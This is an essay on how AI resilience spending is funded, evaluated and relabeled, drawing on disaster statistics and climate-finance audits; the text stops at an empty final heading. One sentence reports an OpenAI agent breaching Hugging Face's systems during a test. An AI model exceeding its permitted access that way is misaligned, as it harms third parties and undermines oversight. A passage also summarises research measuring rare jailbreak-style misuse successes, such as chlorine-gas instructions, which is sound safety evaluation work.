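# Measuring and accounting for general resilience spending against AI risks

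## What AI resilience spending is and what its critics say

AI resilience is the ability of societal systems such as hospitals, banks, power grids and public agencies to absorb, adapt to and recover from the shocks and harms that AI causes or makes worse. Most AI safety work focuses on the AI itself. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release and limit who can use them. Resilience work is based on the expectation that some of these safeguards will fail. If a criminal gets hold of a capable model, or an AI agent does something nobody intended, the damage depends on how well the rest of society has prepared.

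Governments, foundations and AI companies now pay for that preparation, in amounts from research grants of £200,000 to a share of a $25 billion pledge. Much of what they buy sounds sensible, but it is harder to tell whether it reduces the harm from AI, partly because people use the word "resilience" so loosely.

### From money to less harm

An invented example helps here. A network of twelve hospitals expects criminals to use AI to find holes in its software faster than its staff can patch them, and it sets aside $6 million to prepare. Program evaluators would lay out what happens next as a results chain, the sequence that leads from money to reduced harm:

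| Stage | Meaning | In the hospital network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Money and staff time | $6 million over two years |
| Activity | What people do with it | Engineers split the network into isolated segments and set up offline backups; nurses practice working on paper |
| Output | Things delivered | Backups at all twelve hospitals, 3,000 trained staff |
| Outcome | Changed performance | Restoring patient records takes two days, down from nine |
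| Impact | Less harm | Fewer canceled operations and fewer deaths when an attack comes |

Each row is harder to observe than the one above it. An accountant can confirm the $6 million, and a visitor can count the backups. To learn whether recovery takes two days, somebody has to shut a system down and time it. The last row can be measured only after an actual attack, and even then the network has to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the program. If the hospitals' insurer was about to require offline backups, part of the $6 million paid for things the hospitals would have bought anyway. Evaluators use "additionality" for the share that would not have happened otherwise.

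Even well short of that last row, the network can let outsiders check its progress by setting milestones, which are stated results with dates. An outsider could check whether "all twelve hospitals restore their records within 48 hours by December 2027", but not whether the network has met a goal like "strengthen our cyber readiness".

### One threat or many

General resilience spending pays for capacities meant to help against many threats, including ones nobody has named. Threat-specific spending targets one named way harm could occur. The two are easily confused because a purchase made with one threat in mind can help against others. The network bought its backups with AI-assisted attackers in mind, but they work just as well after a flood in the server room.

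Some rough arithmetic shows the difference between the two. Suppose each hospital has a 5% chance per year of an attack that takes down its records, and each day without records costs it $500,000. Saving seven days is then worth 0.05 × 7 × $500,000 = $175,000 a year per hospital, or $2.1 million across the network, and the program pays for itself in a little under three years. Floods, at 1% a year and with the same seven days saved, add another $420,000 a year across the network. Including botched software updates, and then threats nobody has thought of yet, raises the total further, but the probabilities become harder to estimate. General spending covers many such threats, and its supporters are right that the benefits could add up to a lot, but nobody can estimate the benefits from the threats that make it general.

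Real programs fall all along this scale. DNA order screening is near the specific end. Companies that make DNA check each order for dangerous sequences, so that someone with AI-supplied instructions cannot simply buy the ingredients of a pathogen. Public education, incident response protocols and insurance are near the general end. An international scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, published in 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists these three as cross-cutting measures. Most of the other examples on its list address a named risk, such as biological attack, cyberattack or synthetic media.

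Some biosecurity measures fall between general and threat-specific resilience. Wojciech Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and heads the resilience program at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to the company. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he gives priority to "pathogen-agnostic" measures, which work without anyone knowing in advance which pathogen is coming. Indoor air cleaning, for example, is general within biology but doesn't help a hospital whose records have been locked by a cyberattack.

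One grant from that program funds a broad detection method but sets a narrow target. SecureBio, a nonprofit, reads all the genetic material in samples of wastewater and nasal swabs, while older systems look for pathogens on a list. According to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*, the Foundation gave it $17.2 million, partly to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three. Anyone with access to the timing records could check whether it met that target. Meeting it would be an outcome, but the impact would depend on somebody acting on the alarm. SecureBio acknowledges that detection is only worth having if it comes fast enough to trigger an effective response.

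A program's breadth doesn't determine how vague its goals are. A program that covers every pathogen can have a numerical target, and one that covers a single threat can have no goal more specific than to "enhance" something.

### Who pays, and how much

The largest figure in the field is the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion, which the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, says in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* is for both curing diseases and AI resilience. Neither Taylor nor Zaremba says how much goes to each. The commitment had no timetable when The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* covered the Foundation's first grants in December 2025, and Zaremba's only indication of timing is "in the years ahead."

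The nearer commitment is at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026. Taylor divides that among four programs: life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and support for communities. In August the OpenAI Foundation described itself as "well on our way" to the total but didn't break the amount down. The only figure for resilience alone comes from Zaremba, who said the Foundation was working to finalize more than $130 million in grants. That is about 13% of the one-year goal and 0.5% of the $25 billion.

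Zaremba promised to share those grants publicly soon. On October 1, the resilience link on the OpenAI Foundation's home page still led to his essay. On November 5, none of the ten latest posts on the Foundation's news page listed resilience grants, though one introduced the community fund's grantees. The SecureBio grant became public because SecureBio announced it. If that grant is part of the $130 million, it makes up roughly an eighth of the total.

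The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, up to £4 million in all, for projects that safeguard societal systems. A much bigger program followed in October 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent nonprofit with "up to £300mn" in backing. The lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million of the total. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic is contributing up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The notice includes no estimate of how much earlier outbreaks would be detected or how much faster vaccines and treatments would arrive.

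Credits make these totals hard to add up. A company that gives away the use of its own model probably bears a cost well below the list price, so £100 million in credits is not equivalent to £100 million in cash, even when the lab needs both. The same problem applies to the biggest cyber commitment so far, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September 2026. It promises people who protect essential services $1 billion in subsidized access to the company's security models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. Operators in the United States come first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), which also notes that one of OpenAI's own agents had breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. For the invented hospital network, an offer like this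 would be an input, and the network would still need engineers with the time to fix what the models find.

The remaining sums are small. Microsoft and OpenAI put $2 million into a Societal Resilience Fund for work such as watermarking AI-generated media and educating the public about risks. Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact. In August 2026 OpenAI made grants to 14 outside projects, which its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes as promoting economic opportunity and societal resilience. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

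### The case for spending broadly

Supporters of resilience argue that controlling AI at its source has limits. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that restricting what developers build becomes less feasible as more developers are able to build it, and that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, illustrate these limits because developers cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards. The paper therefore proposes reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Society can do this by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, or remedying the damage. In the hospital network, isolated segments are a defense and offline backups are a remedy.

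Uncertainty about the future is a second argument for resilience, and for breadth in particular. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk because experts disagree so deeply about where AI is going. A policy that helps only under one forecast is risky because that forecast may be wrong, while better incident response is useful under nearly all of them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. The funding figures fit that description, at least compared with what investors spend on building AI.

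Brian Jackson, of the research organization RAND, makes an economic case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that some failures, which Perrow called "normal accidents", are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, however good the safety devices. AI agents are quickly being deployed in such systems. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which almost a quarter made at least moderate use of agents but only one in five had a mature model for governing them. He expects a steady run of incidents that each cost millions to billions of dollars and fall well short of a national catastrophe, but together reduce the benefits of AI. On this view, what matters is the net benefit a country or firm accumulates over the years, so one that adopts AI later but loses less to accidents could overtake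 the early leader.

This is a persuasive argument for caring about resilience, but it is much less useful for judging whether a resilience program works. Jackson's four scenarios all assume large benefits from AI and vary only the kind and size of the risks, so the conclusion that resilience matters more when risks are worse nearly follows from the setup. He also assumes that policy can produce the endurance he has in mind, and he draws on civil defense and the preparedness strategies that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those strategies are a weak precedent for showing that such programs produce results.

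Zaremba prefers the older precedents of fire and electricity. Fires used to burn down cities until societies developed hydrants, fire-resistant materials, professional fire departments and building codes. Electricity killed workers and bystanders until insulation, circuit breakers, an electrical code and independent testing laboratories made it safe enough for a child to flip a switch. This history is encouraging, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. What he calls an ecosystem grew largely out of highly threat-specific parts such as circuit breakers, which a laboratory can test to see whether they trip.

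The better argument for breadth is that the parts depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline employees could not get to work by road or rail. Each operator had reason to fix its own system but little reason to pay for fixing another's. Our hospitals could restore their records in two days and still turn patients away because the ambulance dispatcher's system was down. Because the benefits of resilience are spread widely, everyone who could pay for it is tempted to underinvest, and the usual remedy is public or charitable money.

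### Three claims against it

Critics of this spending claim that nobody can evaluate its effects, that the "resilience" label can be applied to whatever a funder is doing, and that programs spend money without producing results. They run these claims together, but each needs different evidence and could be true without the others. For example, a badly labeled program may work very well, and a program may go unevaluated for years even though it would be easy to evaluate.

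The 2026 international assessment describes current AI resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most of the measures work in an AI context. Incident response for cyberattacks is relatively mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is still at an early stage. A measure that works in one place may also fail in another, because languages, incomes and institutions differ. Even the data the assessment presents on preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are opinions, from a World Economic Forum survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their countries were.

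It is also uncertain whether resilience spending reduces or increases risk. An attacker can use the same tool that the hospital's engineers use to find software flaws, and the experts warn that well-meant resilience research may make some risks worse.

"Untested" describes the current evidence and does not mean that evaluation is impossible. The same experts recommend pilots, monitoring after deployment and incident reporting to improve that evidence. They also note that research on disasters, climate and health suggests that resilience measures can reduce vulnerability and speed recovery. The critics' stronger claim, that general resilience cannot be evaluated even in principle, is an inference from other fields where disasters are rare. It applies much better to some links of the results chain than to others. Nobody can time a country's recovery from an attack that has not happened, but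 the hospital network can time its own recovery now. Others want to score a whole society's preparedness with indicators, as in the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework.

Both supporters and critics of general spending could use the experts' finding that targeted measures are hard to design as long as nobody knows which risks are most likely or most serious. Supporters will take it as a reason to stay broad, and critics will reply that a funder who cannot say what the danger is also cannot tell whether it has shrunk.

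The complaint about the label comes mainly from climate finance, where critics have accused donors of counting ordinary development projects as adaptation. The boundaries are also loose in AI. The international assessment counts a $50 million OpenAI commitment to AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity as resilience funding. This appears to be the People-First AI Fund. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organizations and a second wave of $9.5 million, which add up to $50 million. The Foundation lists the fund under communities, separately from AI resilience, so counting it as resilience funding gives a different total from the Foundation's own accounts.

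Some definitions of resilience are broader still. The international assessment includes "resistance," meaning measures that make a shock less likely or less severe before it occurs, so it covers DNA screening and multi-factor logins as well as backups. The OpenAI Foundation goes further and includes research on making AI models themselves safe. That research may be worth funding, but resilience is supposed to be the backup for when it fails. Zaremba also treats AI's economic effects as part of the resilience agenda, while the Foundation funds work on them through a separate program. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists both the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Tax Foundation among the recipients of OpenAI's August policy grants.

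Companies also apply the word "resilience" to products. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, expands access to one of the company's biology models for vetted developers and US government partners. The company's website lists the announcement under "Product," among other headings. Five months later, OpenAI made its contribution to the British lab through the same access program. Better tools for pandemic defense may be a real gain. But a loose label shows only that relabeling would be easy. To show that it happened, a critic would have to find existing work that continued unchanged under the new name, and these announcements do not settle whether there was any.

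The most damaging of the three claims is that programs absorb money without results, but it is also the one with the least evidence for AI. It comes from US homeland security, where preparedness grants went out for years without measured results. AI resilience programs are too new for anyone to have seen this happen, so for AI the claim is a prediction about what happens when large sums arrive before anyone has written down what they should achieve. In August the OpenAI Foundation was still hiring a head of grant operations and a chief of staff for its resilience program, so the missing grant list may reflect a small, hurried team more than reluctance to be checked. The British lab would be a fair test of the prediction because it has £100 million of public money and two named capabilities to deliver, but no date or numerical target for either yet.

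## Why avoided disasters are hard to count

The claim that nobody can evaluate resilience spending is strongest at the last link of the results chain, impact. Impact is a difference between two amounts of harm:

impact = expected harm without the program − expected harm with the program

Nobody can observe the harm that would have occurred without a program, but for common harms evaluators can estimate it from a comparison group, such as similar hospitals that did not take part. Catastrophes are so rare that a comparison group would provide almost no data, and even the expected harm with the program in place is mostly a guess.

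Earthquake engineers have estimated avoided deaths under unusually good conditions. *Learning From Success, Not Catastrophe* (2022) covers 70 schools in Nepal's Kathmandu Valley that builders had strengthened before the 2015 Gorkha earthquake. The earthquake struck on a Saturday, when the schools were nearly empty, so the paper estimates how many lives the program would have saved on a school day. For each school, the model multiplies the number of people inside, the chance that the building collapses under the shaking at that site, and the share of occupants a collapse would kill, set at 20%. The model gives 25 deaths with collapse probabilities for ordinary buildings and none with those for strengthened buildings, so the program would have saved about 25 lives. A different map of the shaking raises the estimate to 68.

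The schools' survival is very little evidence for this estimate. Twenty-five deaths at a 20% death rate means 125 people in collapsed buildings, and the schools held 134 people on average, so the model implies an average of about one collapse among the 70 schools without the work. Even without strengthening, there was more than a one-in-three chance that none would collapse. The evidence comes from engineering, particularly curves that relate shaking to collapse, some of which draw on damage to real Nepalese schools. Nobody has similar curves for AI, because we don't know how severe a future AI-assisted attack on a hospital or a bank will be, or how likely either is to fail when attacked.

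### What five quiet years are worth

Without a model like that, the evaluator is left with the record of events. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% yearly rate and a program halves it to 1%. The standard model for rare events is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant rate λ. The chance of exactly k events in t years is

P(k) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

and for k = 0 this is just e^(−λt). If the program does nothing, the chance of five quiet years is e^(−0.10), or 90.5%. If it works, the chance is e^(−0.05), or 95.1%. Five quiet years therefore favor "it works" over "it does nothing" by a ratio of 1.05. Someone who began undecided should now be 51% confident that the program works.

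The ratio in the program's favor grows as e^(0.01t), where t is the number of years without a catastrophe, so it takes about 110 quiet years to reach 3 to 1 and 300 to reach 20 to 1. Five quiet years are almost no evidence, whether a funder cites them to show that the program works or a critic cites them to show that it was a waste. People still argue this way about the Year 2000 computer repairs. A single catastrophe in those five years would be much stronger evidence, at 1.9 to 1 against the program, but even a program that works exactly as promised has a 5% chance of meeting one in that time.

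A proper test of whether a program had halved the annual chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1% would take 972 years. That is the shortest study that meets the usual conventions, which give a useless program at most a 5% chance of passing and a working one at least an 80% chance. The program passes if the number of catastrophes stays at or below a cutoff, in this case 12. Over the 972 years, one would expect 19.4 catastrophes without the program and 9.7 with it. Lu's *samplesizeOneRateExact* describes software for an exact version of this test.

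Two common approximations give similar answers. In both, 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and 80% conventions. Solving the power formula that the software company OriginLab documents gives

t = [(1.645 × √0.02 + 0.842 × √0.01) / (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 1,000 years

and a square-root version, from *Sample Size*, a function for the statistical language R, gives

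t = ¼ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (√0.02 − √0.01)]² ≈ 900 years.

So the test needs a period in which 18 to 20 catastrophes would have happened without the program. Even if the program removed the risk completely, it would take 150 years without a catastrophe to reject the 2% annual rate at the 5% level.

The historical record of wars illustrates this problem. Between 1914 and 1939, a large interstate war (one with at least 26,625 battle deaths) began every 2.7 years on average. From 1940 to 2003, one began every 12.8 years. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) simulated histories in which the causes of war never changed, and found a 62% chance of a peace at least that long and quiet. He estimated that the pattern would have to continue for about another century before it could be distinguished from chance. Even if no large wars began after 2003, this would take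 only a few decades less. He concludes that any change in the causes of war cannot have been dramatic.

Frequency is also easier to measure than damage. Much resilience work, like the hospital network's offline backups, reduces the damage from each attack but not the number of attacks, so an evaluator has to compare average damage. Clauset finds that the larger wars follow a power law, with the chance of a war that kills x people proportional to x^(−1.53). With an exponent that low, the theoretical average is infinite, and the observed average never converges because one new war can outweigh all the earlier ones. If AI catastrophes are distributed at all similarly, an evaluator will learn very little about a program from the average damage over a few events.

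A reduction is much easier to detect when there are more events to count. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, under the same 5% and 80% conventions. They would need to travel 11 billion miles, which would take 100 cars driving nonstop about 500 years. Crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could show a 20% cut in crashes after 65 million miles, or three years.

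Evaluators can also study more places instead of waiting more years. If a security program halved the 5% yearly chance of an attack at each of the twelve hospitals, evaluators would need about 32 years of data to detect the effect, but with 400 such hospitals they could detect it in one year. This works only if the attacks are independent, because an attack that takes down hospitals across a whole country is one event, however many hospitals are in the study.

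### Dividing the credit

Even if catastrophes could be counted and their number fell, someone would still have to work out why. During its two-year program, the hospital network might also get free access to a company's security models, and its insurer and software suppliers might tighten their own rules. If the program and these other changes reach every hospital at the same time, counting attacks cannot separate their effects.

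There may also be no correct way to divide the credit between programs that depend on each other. For example, SecureBio's early warning and a team that responds to it might each leave the yearly risk at 2% alone, but cut it to 1% together. Whichever program started second would then appear to have produced the whole reduction. If each funder claims the benefit that would have been lost without its program, the same reduction is counted twice.

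Counter-terrorism research has a similar problem. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that were at least moderately rigorous evaluations of a counter-terrorism program. In one of these, a United Nations resolution against hijacking seemed to reduce hijackings when metal detectors were introduced alongside it, while resolutions without metal detectors had no detectable effect. The number of hijackings is consistent with the resolution having helped countries adopt the detectors, but also with the detectors alone having caused the reduction.

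The same review gives an example of attackers switching targets. After airports tightened security in the early 1970s, hijackings fell by an average of 6.3 per period (a quarter of a year in most of the studies), while other attacks, including bombings and hostage-taking, rose by 6.8. Taken together, the estimates showed no significant effect, but an evaluator who had looked only at hijackings would have called airport security a clear success. Lum and colleagues warn that their pooled figures are only illustrative, since the studies differ in what they count and over what period. The counts also don't measure harm, as a hijacked airliner and a small bombing each count as one event.

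Target switching is a problem for AI resilience programs that face criminals or other adversaries, but mostly not for those that guard against accidents. If backups stop a gang from profiting by locking hospitals' records, the gang may threaten to publish the records instead. This makes a narrow program look better than it is if evaluators count only the harm from the threat it targets. That is a reason to measure total harm, which is what supporters of general resilience care about, but total harm is also the noisiest thing to measure.

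The underlying rate will change too. All the calculations above assume that it would have stayed at 2% without the program, and for AI that could be wrong within a single grant period. If more capable models double the underlying rate to 4% while the program halves it, the observed rate remains 2% and the program looks useless. If the new models help defenders more than attackers, the rate falls anyway, and a program that did nothing looks very effective. Kalra and Paddock call the safety of human drivers "a moving target" for this reason. US road deaths fell 37% between 1994 and 2013, from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles, much of it because of better vehicle design. This is almost twice the improvement that their 500-year test was meant to detect.

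Reporting AI incidents per million users is an unreliable way to correct for a moving baseline, because the rate falls whenever use grows faster than harm, with or without a resilience program. Clauset warns against the equivalent correction for wars. World population has grown so much that deaths per person nearly always appear to decline, even if wars haven't changed, and there is little evidence that the size of wars rises in line with population.

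### Breadth makes it worse

General programs suffer more from all of this, largely because they spread a limited budget over many pathways to harm. Suppose ten equally likely pathways make up the 2% yearly risk. A narrow program halves one of them. A general program with the same budget trims each of the ten by 5%. Both lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points a year, so they are worth the same, but they are not equally easy to detect. The square-root formula gives these requirements:

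| Program | Baseline rate | Reduction | Baseline events needed | Years needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves the whole risk | 2% | 50% | 18 | 900 |
| Halves one pathway in ten | 0.2% | 50% | 18 | 9,000 |
| Trims all ten pathways | 2% | 5% | 2,400 | 120,000 |

The amount of data needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the proportional reduction, so an effect one-tenth the size needs about a hundred times as many events. The general program can count catastrophes of every kind, which partly offsets this, but it still needs about thirteen times as long as the narrow one. A program that halved the rate of every kind of catastrophe would be the easiest of the three to detect, so breadth isn't the whole problem, but few budgets could buy an effect that large.

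The narrow program also needs investigators who can tell which pathway led to a catastrophe. For threats nobody has named, there is no separate count to use instead.

General programs also often work through longer causal chains. A public course on AI-enabled fraud reduces losses only if people attend, remember what they learned, recognize a scam, and act differently. If each step works 70% of the time, the course helps 24% of the people it was meant for. News coverage, bank warnings and bad experiences also change the same behavior at each step.

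Still, the critique applies to narrow programs too. A wait of 9,000 years is no more practical than one of 120,000. Companies that screen DNA orders cannot count the pandemics they prevented, so a critic who rejects general resilience for lacking that count must also reject DNA screening. Any advantage of threat-specific work must therefore lie earlier in the results chain. An inspector can place test orders for dangerous sequences and see within weeks how many get through. Some general capacities allow the same sort of check. The hospital network could time its recovery and also introduce the new backups at randomly chosen hospitals first.

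In a 2008 paper for RAND, Brian Jackson complained that officials still judged preparedness "in the rearview mirror" of the last disaster. He proposed that they estimate response reliability, the probability that a response system performs as planned, before the next disaster. Neither a test order nor a recovery time measures impact, so somebody still has to argue that better screening or faster recovery means less harm. This argument is usually shorter for a narrow program, and outsiders can check more of its steps.

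### Evidence from smaller events

Evaluators can try to draw conclusions about extreme events from small incidents, which are common enough to count. This assumes that large events come from the same process as small ones and that the program reduces both by the same proportion. Either assumption could be wrong. Clauset's power law, for example, describes only the 51 wars in his data with at least 7,061 deaths. The other 44 fall outside it, so the smaller wars are a poor guide to the larger ones.

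A program's effect can also change with the scale of the attack. Suppose the hospital network's engineers can restore one hospital's records in two days but can only work on two hospitals at a time. If an attack hits all twelve, the last two hospitals get their records back after twelve days.

For AI models, extrapolation from small tests to large-scale use has worked fairly well. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing, such as a model giving instructions for making chlorine gas. A request that a model nearly always refuses may still succeed once in many thousands of attempts, so they estimated each request's probability of success instead of recording one pass or fail. They then took the ten requests with the highest probabilities in the test set, fitted a straight line between a transformed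 version of this probability and the logarithm of the number of requests, and extended the line. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

This is impressive for predicting something that has not happened yet, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for detecting a halving. The method also assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution, and in the misuse tests the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), uses similar statistics to forecast risk on unseen requests. It checks its forecasts by randomly splitting 7,725 paraphrased requests into a test set and a "deployment" set, which guarantees that the two are alike, whereas real attackers look for requests that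 nobody tested. Even a perfect forecast of the model's outputs would not measure how much harm they do, which is what resilience is supposed to change.

Analysts can study near misses, which are closer to the events that matter, by taking a real incident that ended mildly and asking how it could have gone worse. This method is called downward counterfactual analysis. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re applied it to cyberattacks and found that plausible changes to past events could raise insured losses from tens or hundreds of millions to several billion. Gallagher Re has a commercial interest in high loss estimates, but the exercise still helps find weaknesses. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* recommends the method because short records tend to lack the most extreme events, and the scenarios that analysts add by hand have often missed crucial ones too.

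To measure risk from near misses, an analyst has to know how likely a worse outcome was. That probability is usually a judgment, and the risk estimate depends heavily on it. A rise in intercepted attacks is also ambiguous, because it could mean that defenses are improving or that attackers are trying more often. A hospital that installs better monitoring will record more near misses in its first year even if nothing else has changed.

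The remaining option is to ask experts for the chance of a catastrophe with and without the program. Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve within months, but this method assumes that their skill carries over to very rare events. Testing that assumption would again take too long. If one expert puts the yearly risk at 2% and another at 1%, it would take about nine centuries of observation to find out which was right. Even that would not test the estimate for the world without the program.

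## How existing work gets relabeled as resilience

Nobody can count the catastrophes a program prevented, so funders mostly report how much they spent. That figure is much easier to check, but somebody still has to decide which spending counts as resilience.

Relabeling means counting existing or unrelated work as resilience without changing what anyone does. It is easy because resilience spending is defined by its purpose. A new generator is resilience if the hospital bought it in case attackers take down the power grid, but ordinary maintenance if the old one wore out, and an inspector can't tell which by looking at it. Funders usually classify their own projects, they get credit for a large total, and nobody outside reads the files. Even an honest official with 300 projects to classify by Friday will count the doubtful ones, because leaving them out makes her agency look less generous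 and including them carries no penalty.

The amount of new money inside a reported total is

new resilience spending = reported total × share relevant on inspection × share additional

Suppose a government reports $100 million of resilience spending. Outside reviewers read the project files and find that 60% of the money went to work related to resilience. Of that $60 million, 40% paid for things that would not have happened otherwise. The new spending is then $100 million × 60% × 40% = $24 million.

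Reviewers can estimate the relevant share of spending by reading documents, but to estimate the additional share they need evidence of what people would have done without the money. Suppose the hospital network receives $1 million in subsidized access to a security model, then cancels a $600,000 subscription to a rival product. All of the subsidy is relevant to resilience, but only $400,000 of it is additional.

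Researchers have tested both shares most thoroughly in climate finance. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilize $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change, but they never agreed on what counted toward that total.

### How the Rio markers work

Most donors based their reports on the "Rio markers", codes that members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, attach to their aid projects. A project scores 2 for adaptation if adapting to climate change is its principal objective, which is supposed to mean that the donor would not have funded the project without that objective. It scores 1 if adaptation is a significant objective, meaning that the donor designed or adjusted the project with adaptation in mind but had another main purpose. All other projects score 0.

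The OECD designed the markers to describe how far climate concerns had spread through aid. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues explain in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (2017) that the markers work badly for adding up money toward a pledge. The score applies to the whole project, so a $200 million road with $2 million of better drainage (an invented example) can enter the data as $200 million. Many donors count only a fraction of the cost of their "significant" projects toward the pledge, but the fraction ranges from 0 to 100% across countries. A project can also carry several markers, such as biodiversity and desertification, and donors can then count its full cost toward several pledges.

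The biggest weakness was that donors scored their own projects, which better arithmetic would not have fixed. The OECD's staff reviewed the scores in depth only occasionally and otherwise relied on the donors' own checks. In some countries, the people assigning the scores had no more information about a project than the short description in the public database.

### What happened when outsiders checked

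*Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2010) was the largest early check. It covered the older marker for mitigation (cutting emissions) because donors had not yet started using the adaptation marker. Michaelowa and Michaelowa searched the descriptions of 636,962 aid activities for keywords, then checked the hits and the mismatches by hand. Donors had marked 10,414 activities as climate-related. Of these, 4,321 clearly related to mitigation or adaptation, 3,226 clearly did not, and the rest had too little detail in their descriptions to judge. The marked projects included "Savannah elephant vocalization", a "Love movie festival" and, from Belgium, work on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

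That last one looks like a mistake by someone who saw the word "climate", and carelessness probably explains many of the errors. Donors also failed to mark more than half of the projects that did cut emissions, which suggests they weren't simply trying to inflate the total. But the errors were not purely random. Each extra percentage point of green party seats in a donor's parliament went with about 0.1 percentage points more projects marked as climate-related, whatever the projects contained. This estimate was statistically significant in four of six regressions. Michaelowa and Michaelowa call their political effects relatively small, but donors had marked only 1.6% of all projects, so by this estimate ten more points of green seats would raise the marked share by more than half. Governments whose voters cared about the climate seem to have reported more climate aid partly by labeling more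 generously.

Weikmans and colleagues reviewed all 5,200 projects that donors had given the adaptation marker for 2012. They confirmed only 1,317 of the projects and $2.35 billion of the $10.1 billion that donors had claimed. More than half of the miscoded projects were other environmental work, which suggests confusion about what adaptation means. Another 28% had nothing to do with climate or the environment. One donor had marked the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue as adaptation.

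The OECD's instructions set a strict standard, requiring a project's documents to state the adaptation objective explicitly. The researchers had only titles and descriptions, and resources for a single round of coding, so some of the projects they rejected may have been real adaptation work with poor descriptions.

*Climate Adaptation Finance* (Hattle, 2021) reports on a smaller study with better information. The aid charity CARE and local organizations assessed 112 projects in six countries, using project documents and their own knowledge of the country. They checked whether each project described a climate risk, stated an intention to address it, and linked that risk to the activities it paid for. Donors had reported $6.2 billion of adaptation finance for these projects, and the assessors judged $2.6 billion (42%) of it to be over-reported. CARE campaigns for more adaptation money, so it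 has an interest in a low count, but some of the cases are hard to dispute. Japan counted $432 million for a bridge and an expressway in Vietnam as adaptation finance. When CARE asked, Japan's aid agency confirmed that neither project targeted adaptation, but it did not commit to correcting the figures.

The World Bank counted 86% of a $500 million project to rebuild houses in Nepal after the 2015 earthquakes as climate adaptation. The earthquakes were unrelated to climate change, though making the new houses withstand floods and landslides is adaptation. Hattle calculates that the Bank's figure implies spending about $500 to rebuild each house and $3,000 to climate-proof it. Nepalese researchers put the adaptation share at $100 million instead of the reported $428 million.

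Two donors, Japan and the World Bank, account for 84% of the over-reported money. The other 24 donors together over-reported by a net of about 15%, and seven of them, including the European Union, under-reported on balance. So donors who grade themselves do not always inflate their figures, but one that does can distort the combined total, as Japan did by counting the full cost of projects even when adaptation was only a minor objective.

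Estimates of over-reporting depend heavily on the standard used to judge projects, which makes it hard to borrow a single correction factor for AI. In *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, Borst, Wencker and Niekler trained a language model to imitate the coding by Weikmans and colleagues, then ran it on projects that CARE's experts had assessed. The model flagged 54% of the projects as over-reported, while the experts had flagged 22%. Across 46,280 projects from five large donors, the estimated over-reporting rate was 75% by the stricter Weikmans standard and about 30% (±12 points) by CARE's. These are shares of projects, so they don't translate directly into money.

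Part of the gap comes from the length of the project descriptions the coders read. Japan's typical description was 78 characters long, compared with 315 for the other donors, and the model agreed with donors more often when descriptions were longer. The "share relevant on inspection" depends heavily on who inspects the projects and what information they have, so a donor could improve its score by writing more about the same projects.

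Some spending reports give too little detail to check. In 2023 Reuters and Big Local News, a journalism program at Stanford University, examined about a tenth of the reports that countries had filed with the United Nations on all climate finance, including mitigation. They found more than $65 billion described so vaguely that nobody could tell what it had paid for. They also found at least $3 billion for coal power, airports and other projects with little or no connection to the climate. Italy had counted a $4.7 million investment that helped a chocolate maker open shops across Asia. Belgium had counted $8,226 for a romantic film set in the Argentine rainforest because it touches on deforestation. There was no official definition of climate finance, so no country had broken a rule.

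### Old money under a new rule

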